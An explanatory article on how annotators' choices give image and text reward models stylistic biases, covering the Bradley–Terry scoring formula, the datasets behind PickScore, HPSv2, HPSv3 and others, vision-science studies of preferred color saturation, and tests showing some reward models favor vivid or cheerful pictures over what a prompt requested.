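# How annotators' preferences shape the stylistic biases of reward models

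## What is a reward model, and when does its taste count as a bias?

A reward model is a neural network that scores another AI system's outputs, such as pictures or written answers, to predict which ones people would choose. Developers train it on preference data, which records which of two or more outputs a person, called an annotator, chose or ranked higher. The model replaces annotators where asking people would take too long or cost too much. Many reward models give higher scores for presentation, such as vivid color, attractive faces, familiar wording or neat formatting. Since the models learn from human choices, the annotators' psychology is an obvious place to look for the cause.

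Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, used Stable Diffusion v1.5, an image generator from 2022, to generate "a photo of an attractive face". They then blurred the picture and used GPT-Image-2, a much stronger generator from 2026, to restore it as "a photo of an unattractive face". The Stable Diffusion picture has misshapen irises, unnatural teeth and skin that is far too smooth, while the GPT-Image-2 picture has no obvious flaws. Given the neutral caption "a photo of a face", four widely used reward models all scored the Stable Diffusion picture higher. PickScore, for example, gave it 20.52 and the other 20.03. One pair proves little, but it raises the question of what these scores measure.

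### From choices to scores

Nobody can write down a formula for a good picture or a good answer, but people can tell which of two answers is better, and they find this much easier than writing a good one. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's book on training language models with human feedback, gives this as a core reason the method works. An annotator may choose between two images, rank nine of them, or mark on an eight-point scale how much better one answer is than another. Training usually discards the finer detail and keeps only pairs with a winner and a loser. A ranking of four images yields six such pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The winner was judged better only than the other item in its pair, so both answers may still be wrong.

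To get from pairs to scores, most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r is the score, and σ turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. During training, the network scores both outputs of a pair and receives a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability it gave to the annotator's choice. Confident wrong predictions receive a large penalty, and training adjusts the network to reduce the total. The formula uses only differences, so adding ten points to every score changes no prediction. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for text. Several papers on image models write the training penalty in a form that looks different, but *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and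 colleagues, 2025) shows that it is algebraically equivalent.

Suppose two answers have identical content, which scores 2.0 points, and one also has tidy formatting, which adds 0.4. The formatted answer scores 2.4, so the gap is 0.4. Since σ(0.4) is 0.599, the formatted answer wins about 60% of comparisons on style alone.

The reward gap can also be calculated from annotators' choices. If they choose the formatted version in 60 of 100 equal-content pairs, the penalty is lowest when the gap equals ln(0.6/0.4), which is 0.405. So a reward model can acquire a style bonus without any fault in its training, because the bonus accurately reflects what the annotators chose. The bonus then offsets a fixed amount of content quality, so a plain answer whose content is better by 0.4 only draws level with a formatted rival. One that is better by 1.0 would win 73% of the time against a plain rival, but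 65% against a formatted one.

### The models and their uses

Most of the evidence on pictures comes from five image reward models. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first general-purpose one. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) introduced PickScore, which was trained on choices from a public web app. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) introduced HPSv2, trained on the HPD v2 dataset, and Ma and colleagues followed it with HPSv3. MPS comes from *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). All five start from an existing network that relates pictures to text (CLIP, BLIP or Qwen2-VL).

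| Reward model | Starting network | Comparisons in its dataset | Who chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | BLIP | 136,892 | Annotators from a professional labeling company |
| PickScore | CLIP | 583,747 | 4,375 web app users, judging pictures for their own prompts |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 798,090 | 57 contractors without special training in art |
| MPS | CLIP | 918,315 | 198 crowd workers, 28 of them as inspectors |
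| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL | 1.17 million | 9 to 19 annotators for most pairs, Midjourney users for the rest |

Agreement among these five models is weaker evidence than it looks. Three share a starting network, and 720,000 of the 1.52 million pairs in HPSv3's final training mix come from outside its own dataset, from HPD v2, Pick-a-Pic and the ImageReward data. If all five reward the same look, some may have picked up that preference from a shared source rather than independently.

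Their scores also use different scales, so a gap on one model can't be compared with a gap on another. PickScore gaps are easy to convert into probabilities because Kirstain and colleagues put the model's scores directly into the formula above. The 0.49-point gap between the two faces corresponds to a predicted 62% chance that people would choose the flawed, attractive one.

Reward models for text come in two main kinds. A scalar reward model, which fits the definition above exactly, is a language model whose last stage has been changed to return one number per answer. An LLM evaluator is a general chatbot told to pick the better of two answers. Developers use both for the same jobs, but the evaluator may never have been trained on the annotators' comparisons, so its preferences may not come from them.

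The simplest use of a reward model is ranking. Xu and colleagues used ImageReward to pick the best of 64 images for a prompt, and Wu and colleagues rank image generators by their average HPSv2 score over 3,200 prompts. When Kirstain and colleagues used PickScore to select the best of several candidates, human raters preferred the selected image to the generator's ordinary output 71.4% of the time.

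Filtering uses a scorer to decide which images enter a training set. Ma and colleagues wanted to select some 58,000 good photographs from about 5 million collected from the web, but found that the public aesthetic scorer strongly favored oil paintings, so they trained a replacement. If they had not checked, that preference would have passed into the data for the next reward model.

Guiding means adjusting a single picture while the generator is making it, such as by changing the random noise it starts from, to raise the picture's score. Training changes the generator itself. A diffusion model turns noise into a picture through a series of denoising steps, and Xu and colleagues train one by backpropagating the score through one of the last steps. Language model developers use reinforcement learning instead. A small style bonus can matter more when a developer pushes a generator harder toward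 high reward.

### What annotators had to judge

A reward model's score can only reflect the question annotators thought they were answering, and these questions differ a good deal. Mannering and colleagues report that users of the Pick-a-Pic app saw two images and the instruction "Click the image you personally prefer". They could also declare a tie. The instruction mentions neither realism nor the prompt, though the users had written the prompts themselves and presumably cared about them.

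Wu and colleagues gave their contractors a page of rules for ranking images by "universal and personal aesthetic appeal", taking into account prompt match and image quality. An image with greater appeal and quality ranks first even if its rival matches the prompt better, and prompt match decides only when the images are about equally attractive. In one worked example, the prompt asks for a cat with two horns, and the correct ranking puts a clean picture of a cat with elf ears above a blurry, distorted rival. The rule is defensible, but a model trained on these labels correctly learns to put looks before content.

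The rules for HPSv3 are vaguer. They list fine detail, artistry and aesthetics, but annotators simply had to choose the image they preferred, without considering prompt match alone. In two sample tasks that Ma and colleagues published, annotators took 9.6 and 5.7 seconds on average, which leaves little time to check details such as the number of fingers. For MPS, Zhang and colleagues had annotators mark each image from 1 to 5 separately for aesthetics, detail and prompt match, then give an overall mark that combined these with "subjective preferences".

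ImageRewardDB, the dataset behind ImageReward, has the strictest instructions of the five. Annotators rated every image for prompt match and fidelity and flagged harmful content before ranking the set. Xu and colleagues define fidelity in terms of errors. For example, Spider-Man should have two legs and a unicorn should have one horn. But the fidelity scale also includes beauty. Its top mark is described as "No image errors, beautiful and coordinated pictures", so, read strictly, an accurate picture of something drab could not earn it.

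In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2025), more than 40 raters, all AI researchers, judged pairs of images overall and on six separate qualities. Their overall verdicts correlated strongly with their ratings of aesthetics but only weakly with their ratings of object adherence, meaning whether the picture contains the things the prompt named. Because the same person gave all seven ratings for any given pair, a general liking for one picture may have influenced the other ratings and inflated the correlation with aesthetics. It is harder to explain the weak correlation with object adherence this way.

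Most of the instructions given to annotators who judge text are unpublished. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human preferences, are an exception. Lambert notes that as of 2026 no open language model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

A score also leaves out who made each choice. A 60–40 split in favor of vivid pictures could mean that everyone leans slightly toward vividness, or that six people in ten always choose it and the other four never do. The formula gives a bonus of 0.4 in both cases. Pick-a-Pic includes user identifiers, which *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses to fit separate rewards for 631 of the dataset's most active users. This can't be done with HPD v2, because Wu and colleagues did not track which annotator made which choice.

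### A bias relative to what?

A stylistic bias is a systematic difference in score that comes from presentation alone, between outputs that are equal in the quality the score should measure. Whether a preference counts as a bias therefore depends on what that quality is. A bonus for vivid color is an error if the score should measure realism, because it favors pictures that look less like the scene, but it is correct if the score should measure how much people enjoy the pictures and they do enjoy vivid color.

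Appeal and fidelity are separate targets. Appeal is how pleasing an output is to look at or read. Fidelity is how closely an image matches what a real photograph of the scene would show, and the equivalent for text is correctness. The two often go together. For example, a mangled hand in an image is both ugly and wrong.

Human preferences can also differ from standard measures of realism. Image generators have a guidance setting that controls how strongly the prompt steers the image. Kirstain and colleagues observe that people usually find pictures made at high guidance more pleasing, even though these pictures do worse on FID, a standard measure of how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones. When they compared nine generators on captions of everyday photographs, the FID ranking correlated with the human ranking at −0.900, and the PickScore ranking at 0.917. FID ignores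 the prompt and can only score images in bulk, so the negative correlation does not prove that people dislike realism. The two correlations do show that a model can predict people's choices very well even when the usual measure of realism ranks the generators in nearly the opposite order.

Kirstain and colleagues do not see this as a defect. They argue that people mainly use image generators to make fiction, which no camera could capture, so the images shouldn't be judged by their resemblance to photographs. That seems right for someone making fantasy posters. But they built PickScore to estimate how satisfied a user would be, and they also recommend it for evaluating generators in general. A reader of a benchmark table will probably take a higher number to mean a better generator, rather than one that makes prettier images. Much of what looks like bias enters after annotation, when people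 treat a score for appeal as a measure of quality.

A rival definition uses people as the standard instead of an outside target. Bharadwaj and colleagues count a text reward model as miscalibrated when it disagrees with the human majority about a pair of responses. By this definition, an ideal model favors lists exactly as often as people do. This is a sensible way to test whether a model exaggerates its annotators' habits, but it can't detect a habit that the model and the annotators share. If annotators pick a wrong answer because it has bullet points and the reward model picks it too, the measured miscalibration is zero despite the error.

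### Counterfactual pairs

Comparing the average scores of outputs with and without a stylistic feature does not show whether a reward model favors that feature, because the outputs may also differ in other ways that affect the score (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024, *RATE*). Suppose angry reviews happen to contain more typos than cheerful ones. A reward model that deducts 0.3 for typos will then appear to reward cheerfulness, even if mood has no effect on its scores. More data won't help, because the angry reviews will still contain more typos.

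A counterfactual pair avoids this by comparing two versions of the same response that differ, as far as possible, in a single feature. The difference in their scores is then the effect of that feature. Statisticians call the average of this difference over many pairs an average treatment effect, E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))], where X is the prompt and Y(1) and Y(0) are the response with and without the feature.

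Such pairs are hard to get. Researchers usually have a language model rewrite the text, but a model asked to turn an angry review into a cheerful one will also fix the typos, which brings back the false 0.3. Reber and colleagues get around this by rewriting twice. They turn the angry review cheerful, turn the cheerful version angry again, and compare the two rewrites. Neither rewrite has typos, so the gap in the example drops to zero, the correct value. The correction is exact if the side effects are the same in both directions and add to the score.

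Those conditions will not always hold. Bharadwaj and colleagues build their pairs this way, and in one of their sample pairs for length, the short version is a plain sentence on how exercise helps the heart, the muscles and stress. The long version also mentions jogging and cycling, gives a figure of 30 minutes a day and brings in cortisol. It contains more information, so a higher score from a reward model might be justified. Their sample pair for formatting separates style from content much better, because one version lists three benefits in a sentence and the other puts nearly the same three in a numbered list.

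By this standard, the two faces from Mannering and colleagues make a poor pair, because different generators produced them and they differ in eyes, teeth and skin as well as in attractiveness. The example is still suggestive because most of the winner's flaws ought to count against it. Its smooth skin, however, is a flaw by the standard of fidelity but may be part of why it scored higher.

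## Why do people prefer colors more vivid than real ones?

Long before reward models existed, vision scientists were measuring how the colors people like in images differ from accurate ones. They wanted to know how displays and other imaging systems should render color. Much of their work concerns chroma, the strength of a color at a given lightness, which is almost zero for a gray wall and high for a red fire engine. If annotators like more chroma than real scenes have, a reward model that correctly predicts their choices will give vivid pictures higher scores.

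### Better but less natural

In *Perceptual Quality of Color Images of Natural Scenes*, Fedorovskaya, Blommaert and de Ridder (1993) changed the chroma of digitized photographs and had people rate their quality, naturalness and colorfulness. People generally preferred a picture more colorful than the original. They may have mistaken the vivid picture for the more faithful one, or noticed the exaggeration and liked it.

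The same three researchers looked more closely at this in *Naturalness and image quality* (De Ridder, Blommaert and Fedorovskaya, 1995). They converted photographs of natural scenes to CIELUV, a color space that gives each pixel a lightness, a hue angle and a chroma. In some versions they multiplied every pixel's chroma by a constant and kept its lightness and hue. In others they multiplied the hue angle and kept the rest. Ten subjects then rated each picture's quality and naturalness on numerical scales. The two ratings mostly moved together, and both dropped as soon as the hues departed from the original. When chroma changed, the ratings diverged slightly but systematically, because the subjects preferred more colorful pictures even though they rated them as somewhat unnatural.

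In a second paper titled *Naturalness and Image Quality*, De Ridder (1996) varied saturation at several levels of lightness. Ratings of colorfulness rose steadily with saturation, but quality and naturalness each rose to a peak and then fell. The gap between quality and naturalness was clearest at the original lightness and smallest in the darkest pictures.

*Influence of Chroma variations on Naturalness and Image Quality of Stereoscopic Images* (Kuijsters, IJsselsteijn and colleagues, 2009) gives the fullest numbers. Its 20 participants, nine Philips Research employees and 11 students, viewed two scenes on a glasses-free 3D display. The researchers multiplied each scene's chroma by 0.4, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 or 1.8 and showed every version at five levels of depth, one of them flat. Participants rated the pictures one at a time for quality, naturalness and depth, in separate sessions, on a scale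 from "bad" to "excellent". Quality peaked at a multiplier of 1.2 and naturalness at 1.0, the original chroma. Both were lower at 0.4, 0.8 and 1.8.

The shift was tiny, however. Kuijsters and colleagues subtracted each picture's naturalness score from its quality score and tested whether chroma changed the difference. For the pictures with depth it did (p = 0.001), but chroma accounted for only about 0.1% of the variation, a tenth of their threshold for a small effect. For the flat pictures the shift was not significant (p = 0.891), but that test used 240 pairs of ratings rather than 960, so it could easily have missed an effect that small. Annotators look at flat pictures, and the evidence for those comes mainly from the older experiments. An overlapping group of researchers ran those experiments, at least one of them with only ten subjects.

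The peak locations are also approximate. There was no multiplier between 1.0 and 1.2, or between 1.2 and 1.4, so the best chroma could lie anywhere between 1.0 and 1.4. The display clipped some of the strongest colors, so part of the drop at 1.8 may come from lost detail. A multiplier of 1.0 means the original photograph, whose colors may already differ from those of the scene.

### Seeing clearly and looking right

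A distinction in *Image Quality Semantics* (Janssen and Blommaert, 1997) may explain why chroma separates the two judgments when hue does not. The paper proposes that a good picture has to be useful, meaning that what the viewer sees is precise, and natural, meaning that it matches the viewer's stored knowledge of what the world looks like. In practice, usefulness mostly means how well the viewer can tell things apart.

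Multiplying chroma makes things easier to tell apart. Take two leaves of the same hue and lightness, one with a chroma of 30 and the other 40. At a multiplier of 1.2 they have 36 and 48, so the difference between them grows from 10 to 12, and the edge where they overlap stands out more. Changing the hues moves colors around the color circle, which brings some pairs closer and pushes others apart, with no overall gain. On this account, then, extra chroma costs some naturalness and buys some usefulness, while a hue shift costs naturalness and buys nothing. The earlier experiments that Kuijsters and colleagues review fit this pattern:

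| Change to the picture | Spreads colors or tones apart overall? | What people preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Hue | No | The original, which also looked most natural |
| Color temperature of white | No | The original, which also looked most natural |
| Chroma | Yes | More chroma than looked natural |
| Brightness contrast, in black-and-white pictures | Yes | More contrast than looked natural |

A little algebra shows why the best-liked picture ends up beyond the most natural one. Let k be the chroma multiplier. Suppose naturalness is 1 − a(k − 1)², which peaks at the original, and usefulness is bk, which rises steadily. If quality is the sum of the two, it peaks at

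k = 1 + b / (2a)

which is above 1 whenever usefulness counts for anything. A peak at 1.2 requires b = 0.4a. With a set to 1, going from 1.0 to 1.2 costs 0.04 in naturalness and gains 0.08 in usefulness. Going on to 1.4 costs another 0.12 and gains only 0.08. The naturalness curve is almost flat near its top, so the first bit of extra color is nearly free. These numbers are made up, but Yendrikhovski, Blommaert and de Ridder (1998), in *Perceptually optimal color reproduction*, proposed a model of much this form, with perceived colorfulness in the place of usefulness.

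Ratings of quality and naturalness can't show whether people like color for its own sake, as the colorfulness explanation implies, or like to see clearly, as the usefulness explanation implies. Kuijsters and colleagues never measured how well their participants could distinguish objects, but they found that ratings of depth rose slightly with chroma, even in the flat pictures. This suggests that stronger color helped people separate near things from far ones.

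Their other result counts against the account. If the account is right, adding real depth should make a picture more useful and more natural, and so raise its quality. This was a new prediction, and it failed. Naturalness rose, but quality stayed level and then fell at the greatest depth, where the display blurred parts of the picture. Kuijsters and colleagues conclude that the account does not apply to stereoscopic images. It may still be right for flat ones, but its fit to the first chroma experiments is not much of a test, because those experiments came before the account.

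### Greener grass

People judge whether a color looks natural by comparing it with their memory, and they remember familiar colors inaccurately. Kimura, Wada and colleagues (2013), in *Memory Color Effect Induced by Familiarity of Brand Logos*, describe Bartleson's classic experiment. He asked people to pick, from 931 color samples, the one that best represented each of ten familiar things, such as green grass, red brick and beach sand. He then compared their picks with measurements of the real objects. People remembered grass as greener than it is and brick as redder, and for eight of the ten objects the remembered color was more saturated than the real one.

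Pérez-Carpinell and colleagues, whose later work Kimura and colleagues also describe, found a narrower effect. Objects with strong colors became stronger in memory, but objects with moderate or weak colors stayed the same or became duller. So memory seems to exaggerate whatever is already distinctive about a color.

Memory can also change what people see. When Hansen and colleagues asked observers to adjust a picture of a banana until it looked gray, the observers made it slightly blue. A truly gray banana still looked a little yellow to them, so they added blue to cancel the yellow. Kimura and colleagues repeated this with company logos and 14 Japanese students, and found the effect only for logos the students saw all the time.

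Exaggerated memories of color can't fully explain why people like vivid photographs. If a faithful picture of a lawn looked dull only because people remember lawns as greener, the vivid picture would also look the most natural, and the peaks for preference and naturalness would coincide somewhere above 1.0. Kuijsters and colleagues found the naturalness peak at 1.0. Memory color may make people more forgiving of a lawn that is too green, but it doesn't explain why they prefer pictures that they themselves rate as less natural.

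People tolerate less color exaggeration in some objects than in others. According to *Color reproduction and the naturalness constraint* (1999), people judge the naturalness of skin, grass and sky more consistently than that of a shirt, which could be any color. The paper suggests that the most critical object determines how natural the whole picture looks. If so, people should tolerate less extra chroma in a picture with a face in it than in one of a market stall.

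### Liking a color for the things that have it

People also have preferences among plain colored squares, which have no objects to tell apart and no original to match. In *An Ecological Valence Theory of Human Color Preferences* (Schloss and Palmer, 2009), 48 people in Berkeley rated 32 colors, consisting of eight hues in saturated, light, muted and dark versions. On average, the participants liked the saturated colors more than the light and muted ones, but only the men preferred saturated to muted colors, as the women liked both equally. How blue or yellow a color looked accounted for 34% of the variation in the average ratings, and saturation for another 17%.

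Schloss and Palmer explain color preferences by analogy with taste. People can't sense the nutrients in food directly, so they rely on taste, and through evolution and experience they come to like sweet things and dislike bitter ones. Color preferences could similarly lead people toward clear skies and clean water and away from feces and rotten fruit. Their ecological valence theory holds that people like a color to the extent that they like things of that color.

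To test this, they showed each color for 20 seconds to 74 students, who wrote down everything they associated with it. After removing abstract ideas, things that come in any color and answers that only one person gave, they grouped the rest into 280 kinds of object. A separate group of 98 students rated how appealing each kind was, from its description alone. From such ratings they calculate a color's score, the weighted affective valence estimate or WAVE:

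W(c) = (1/n) × Σ w(c,o) × v(o)

Here n is the number of things people associate with color c, w(c,o) is how closely thing o matches the color, and v(o) is how much people like the thing. Al-Rasheed, Franklin and Maule (2022), in *A test of the ecological valence theory of color preference*, publish the ratings behind their scores, so it is possible to follow the arithmetic. These are three of the things that Saudi students associated with each of two colors, with liking on a scale from −200 to 200 and the match rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

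| Color | Thing | Match | Liking | Match × liking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated blue | Sea | 0.82 | 120 | 99 |
| Saturated blue | Sky | 0.80 | 153 | 122 |
| Saturated blue | Pool | 0.81 | 92 | 75 |
| Dark orange (brown) | Chocolate | 0.76 | 89 | 67 |
| Dark orange (brown) | Mud | 0.64 | −46 | −30 |
| Dark orange (brown) | Feces | 0.60 | −157 | −94 |

On these three things alone, blue scores 99 and brown −19. The full lists are longer, but other students also liked the blue more than the brown when they saw the two colors as plain squares, rating them 57 and −54.

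Palmer and Schloss (2010), in *Human preference for individual colors*, report that the WAVE predicts 80% of the variance between colors in US adults' average ratings. The theory does much worse at predicting what any one person likes. The result also leaves the direction of cause open, since people might like the sea partly because it is blue. *Seasonal Variations in Color Preference* offers some evidence that people's feelings about things influence which colors they like. Participants liked dark reds, browns and olives more in the fall than at other times of year, when things with those colors were presumably on their minds.

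The theory does less well outside the United States. Al-Rasheed and colleagues tested it on 409 Saudi students, using 24 colors instead of 32 and different students for each of the four tasks. Objects explained 50% of the variance in average preference. Abstract associations such as love and calm explained 29%, and a model that weighted objects and ideas separately explained 59%. Al-Rasheed and colleagues also list earlier tests, in which objects explained 61% of the variance for British participants and 37% for Japanese ones. Among the Himba, an indigenous people of northern Namibia, objects explained 23%, but the relationship was reversed, and people preferred colors they associated with unpleasant things. Saturation was the best predictor of which colors the Himba liked.

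The theory could explain a liking for strong colors if those colors belong to things people like more, as a deep blue belongs to a clear sky and a pale grayish one to haze. This explanation is plausible, but it extends the theory, which was tested on isolated squares. It also makes the preference depend on what the annotators have around them and how they feel about it.

### How far the preference goes

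People's preference for added chroma follows an inverted U, and in the one experiment with published multipliers it peaked well before 1.8. A reward model that had learned only this preference would give its highest score to a picture slightly more vivid than the original, and lower scores to anything more vivid than that. If its scores kept rising with chroma, annotators' taste for color could not fully explain them.

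The amount of extra chroma people prefer also varies from picture to picture. Kalenova, Toivanen and Bochko adjusted the colors of several scenes and found that some looked best close to the original, while others looked best with significantly different colors.

Whether people prefer vivid colors also depends on the object. In *Most and Least Preferred Colours Differ According to Object Context*, Jonauskaite, Mohr and colleagues (2016) analyzed the choices of 85 students in Lausanne, who used a color picker to select their favorite and least favorite colors in general, for the walls of a room and for a T-shirt. Their favorite colors in general had somewhat more chroma than their least favorite, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.081). For T-shirts, their favorites clearly had less chroma than their least favorite colors. Someone who likes bright red on a screen may therefore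 not want to wear it, and presumably wouldn't want every shirt in a picture to be that color either.

Photographs are closer to what annotators judge. Lin, Mottaghi and Shams (2023), in *The effects of color and saturation on the enjoyment of real-life images*, showed 33 students 400 photographs, half pleasant and half unpleasant. Each student saw every photograph for one second on two occasions about a day apart, once in its original colors and once at half the saturation. On a scale from −100 to 100, pleasant photographs averaged 30.8 in their original colors and 29.0 at half saturation. Unpleasant ones also averaged slightly higher in their original colors, at −36.5 against −37.0.

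The gap was under two points, which is small, but it was consistent across students. When Lin and colleagues asked afterward whether the students had noticed any pattern in the pictures, none mentioned saturation. Annotators usually see two pictures side by side, which makes a difference in color easier to spot, but some may still choose the more saturated picture without realizing that color decided it. Lin and colleagues suggest that weaker color may make a picture harder to process and so less pleasant. Their experiment shows that people enjoy washed-out photographs less, but it didn't test whether people enjoy exaggerated color more, because it only reduced saturation.

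In *Aesthetic Evaluation of Digitally Reproduced Art Images*, Reymond, Pelowski and colleagues (2020) increased the saturation of 16 impressionist and expressionist paintings and showed both versions to 72 psychology students and 75 students of art or art history. The change had no major effect on how much people liked the paintings, but it did affect other reactions, such as interest and confusion. In these other reactions, the psychology students responded more positively to the vivid versions, while the art students found them more confusing. Many prompts ask image generators for paintings and illustrations, and the lack of an effect on liking suggests that the photograph results may not apply to those images.

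Preferences also vary by culture. In Al-Rasheed and colleagues' data, Saudi students on average rated the light version of a color higher than the saturated version for seven of the eight hues, the reverse of what Schloss and Palmer found in Berkeley. The two versions differ in lightness as well as chroma, so chroma may not be the reason. The averages can also obscure disagreement between men and women. Light purple averaged +3 overall, but Saudi men rated it at −54 and Saudi women at +60.

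*Effects of visual diet on colour discrimination and preference* (Skelton, Maule and colleagues, 2024) compared people in Sussex with members of Ecuador's indigenous Chachi community, some living in the rainforest and some in the capital, Quito. Participants judged abstract patterns, each built from a different pair of opposite hues, and wore cameras that recorded the colors around them. People in Sussex and Quito tended to prefer the hues that are most saturated in everyday scenes. The rainforest group showed this tendency only weakly, and ancestry is unlikely to be the reason, since the people in Quito were also Chachi. However, the two Chachi groups did slightly different tasks, as those in Quito ranked the patterns and those in the rainforest rated them.

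How strongly a reward model favors vivid colors should therefore depend on who the annotators are. HPSv2's contractors had no special training in art, so they probably resemble Reymond's psychology students more than her art students.

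## Do image reward models prefer vivid, polished pictures too?

People like photographs with slightly exaggerated color. In *Too Vivid to Be Real*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested how reward models respond to it. They multiplied the saturation of real photographs by various factors and compared the reward models' scores for each version with their scores for the original. Since only the saturation changed, each altered photograph and its original make a good counterfactual pair.

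PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv3 and MPS all gave higher scores to unnaturally vivid versions of pictures. Fang and colleagues give no figure for the size of this effect in any of the models. They also don't discuss whether the scores fall at extreme saturation, as human ratings do, so it is unclear whether the models copy people's taste or exaggerate it. "Unnaturally vivid" fits both cases, because people's favorite versions also looked slightly unnatural to them.

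### Ranking pictures by guidance

Fang and colleagues also wanted a score for realistic color. To train one, they needed many pictures in a known order of realism, and they got that order from the generator's guidance setting, or guidance scale. At each denoising step, the generator predicts the noise in the picture twice, once with the prompt and once without it. The guidance scale, s, multiplies the difference:

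prediction = without prompt + s × (with prompt − without prompt)

At s = 1, the result is just the prediction with the prompt. Suppose that for one value in the picture the network predicts 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it. At s = 7.5 the result is 0.95, and at s = 30 it is 3.2, far beyond either prediction. Lim and Gandelsman (2026) explain in *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* that a larger scale makes pictures follow the prompt more closely but also makes them less varied and can oversaturate them. Very small scales produce faded colors.

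The Color Fidelity Dataset starts with 189,490 real photographs of people, animals, food, streets and other everyday subjects. An AI model wrote a caption for each photograph, and image generators used the caption to make six pictures, at guidance scales of 7.5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. Each photograph and its six synthetic versions form a group of seven, for a total of about 1.33 million images. The photograph is ranked as the most realistic image in its group, followed by the synthetic versions in order of increasing guidance.

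The Color Fidelity Metric is a network that Fang and colleagues trained to reproduce this order. It starts from Qwen2-VL, as HPSv3 does, and gives each picture a score r based on the picture and its caption. During training, the scores in a group become estimated ranks:

rank of picture i = 1 + Σ σ((r_j − r_i) / 0.1)

The sum runs over the pictures j in the group. A picture that clearly outscores picture i adds almost 1 to picture i's rank, and one that scores clearly lower adds almost nothing. The training penalty is the average squared difference between these ranks and the true order from 1 to 7. When Fang and colleagues instead trained on separate pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry penalty, accuracy fell by five to seven points. Leaving out the captions lowered accuracy by about six points, presumably because the right color depends on what the picture is supposed to show.

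Fang and colleagues compared the metric with existing reward models on two sets of 5,000 pairs. One set paired pictures generated at neighboring guidance scales, such as 10 and 15. The other paired a photograph with a version of it generated at a guidance scale of 7.5. A model was correct if it gave the higher score to the photograph or to the picture with the lower guidance scale, so random guessing would be correct half the time. Trained annotators also rated the color realism of 6,690 generated pictures, and the researchers correlated these ratings with each model's scores.

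| Model | Correct, neighboring guidance scales | Correct, photograph against generated picture | Correlation with human realism ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 44.3% | 42.7% | 0.63 |
| MPS | 44.4% | 46.2% | 0.67 |
| PickScore | 51.4% | 48.5% | 0.71 |
| HPSv3 | 57.5% | 58.3% | 0.74 |
| Color Fidelity Metric | 83.6% | 80.1% | 0.85 |

Fang and colleagues blame the low accuracy of the existing models on a bias toward vivid, high-contrast pictures. That fits ImageReward and MPS, which scored the more heavily guided picture higher in more than half of the pairs. With 5,000 pairs, chance alone would rarely move a result more than 1.5 percentage points from 50%, so the tendency is real, though mild. PickScore's results were close to chance. HPSv3 more often scored the less guided picture higher, even though it had favored vivid photographs in the saturation test. The most likely reason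 is that high guidance damages a picture in other ways, and HPSv3 penalizes the damage more than it rewards the color.

Four older measures of image quality, designed to detect flaws in photographs, did far worse, scoring the real photograph higher in only 21.5% to 24.0% of pairs. They included CLIPIQA, which Fang and colleagues had used to select the photographs.

All of this assumes that more guidance means less realism. That is reasonable at the top of the range, since few people would mistake a picture made at a scale of 30 for a photograph. The assumption is weaker between 7.5 and 10, because the best setting differs from one generator to another. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that guidance causes only some of generators' color errors. The dataset also has few faded pictures, since it has none from very low scales, so a network could do well on it by learning that duller pictures are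 always more realistic. The accuracy figures can't rule this out, because the correct answers for the test pairs are based on the same assumption. The human ratings are a better check, and the metric does best on those too. However, the existing reward models also track those ratings fairly well, so they can favor vivid color and still detect most of what makes a picture look fake.

### When the prompt asks for an ugly picture

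Saturation is one part of a look that also includes good lighting, sharp detail and cheerful subjects. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested what happens when a user explicitly asks for something else. They had a language model rewrite 300 captions of everyday photographs so that each requested two to four qualities that people usually dislike, such as blur, bad lighting or gloom. Image generators made one picture from each original caption and another from the rewritten prompt. The reward models then scored both pictures against the rewritten prompt.

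In one pair, the prompt asked for poor lighting and a noisy, low-quality image. HPSv3 gave 0.17 to the picture that followed the prompt and 11.56 to the clean picture that ignored it. To score whole sets of pairs, Guo and colleagues used a large Qwen model to judge which picture fit the prompt better. Its judgments agreed well with those of human raters, but the same model had written the prompts, so it may have rated pictures that followed them too favorably.

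| Reward model | Agreed with the verdict | What its annotators judged |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 85.1% | Which picture they preferred for a prompt of their own |
| ImageReward | 76.2% | Prompt match and fidelity, then an overall ranking |
| MPS | 70.6% | Aesthetics, detail and prompt match, then an overall mark |
| HPSv2.1, a later version of HPSv2 | 56.5% | Appeal first, with prompt match deciding close cases |
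| HPSv3 | 38.1% | Which picture they preferred, not prompt match alone |

HPSv3 therefore favored the wrong picture in most pairs. The prompts were probably not too hard for it to interpret, because versions of CLIP and BLIP that are much smaller and were not trained on human preferences scored 91.3% and 96.5%. PickScore did about as well as GPT-5-Chat, a general chatbot that scored 85.3%, so Guo and colleagues' conclusion that reward models in general do very poorly at this task is too sweeping. However, the scoring put the chatbot at a disadvantage by counting its ties as votes for the clean picture.

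The results match what the annotators judged, and under the rules for HPSv2 the clean picture often should win. The ranking is what we would expect if the annotators' instructions caused it, but the five models also differ in size, age and training images, so comparing them can't establish the cause. Guo and colleagues accept that the models identify pleasing pictures, as intended, but object to using one average standard of beauty to override what a user requested.

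The clean and ugly pictures in these pairs can differ in many ways, so Guo and colleagues also ran a narrower test. They generated pictures of happy people and used an image editor to make the same people look angry, fearful or sad, leaving the rest of the picture alone. When the prompt described the negative emotion, HPSv3 scored the matching picture higher only 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. The figures for HPSv2 were 70%, 64% and 88%. This is strong evidence that HPSv3 rewards cheerfulness, often more than it rewards following the prompt.

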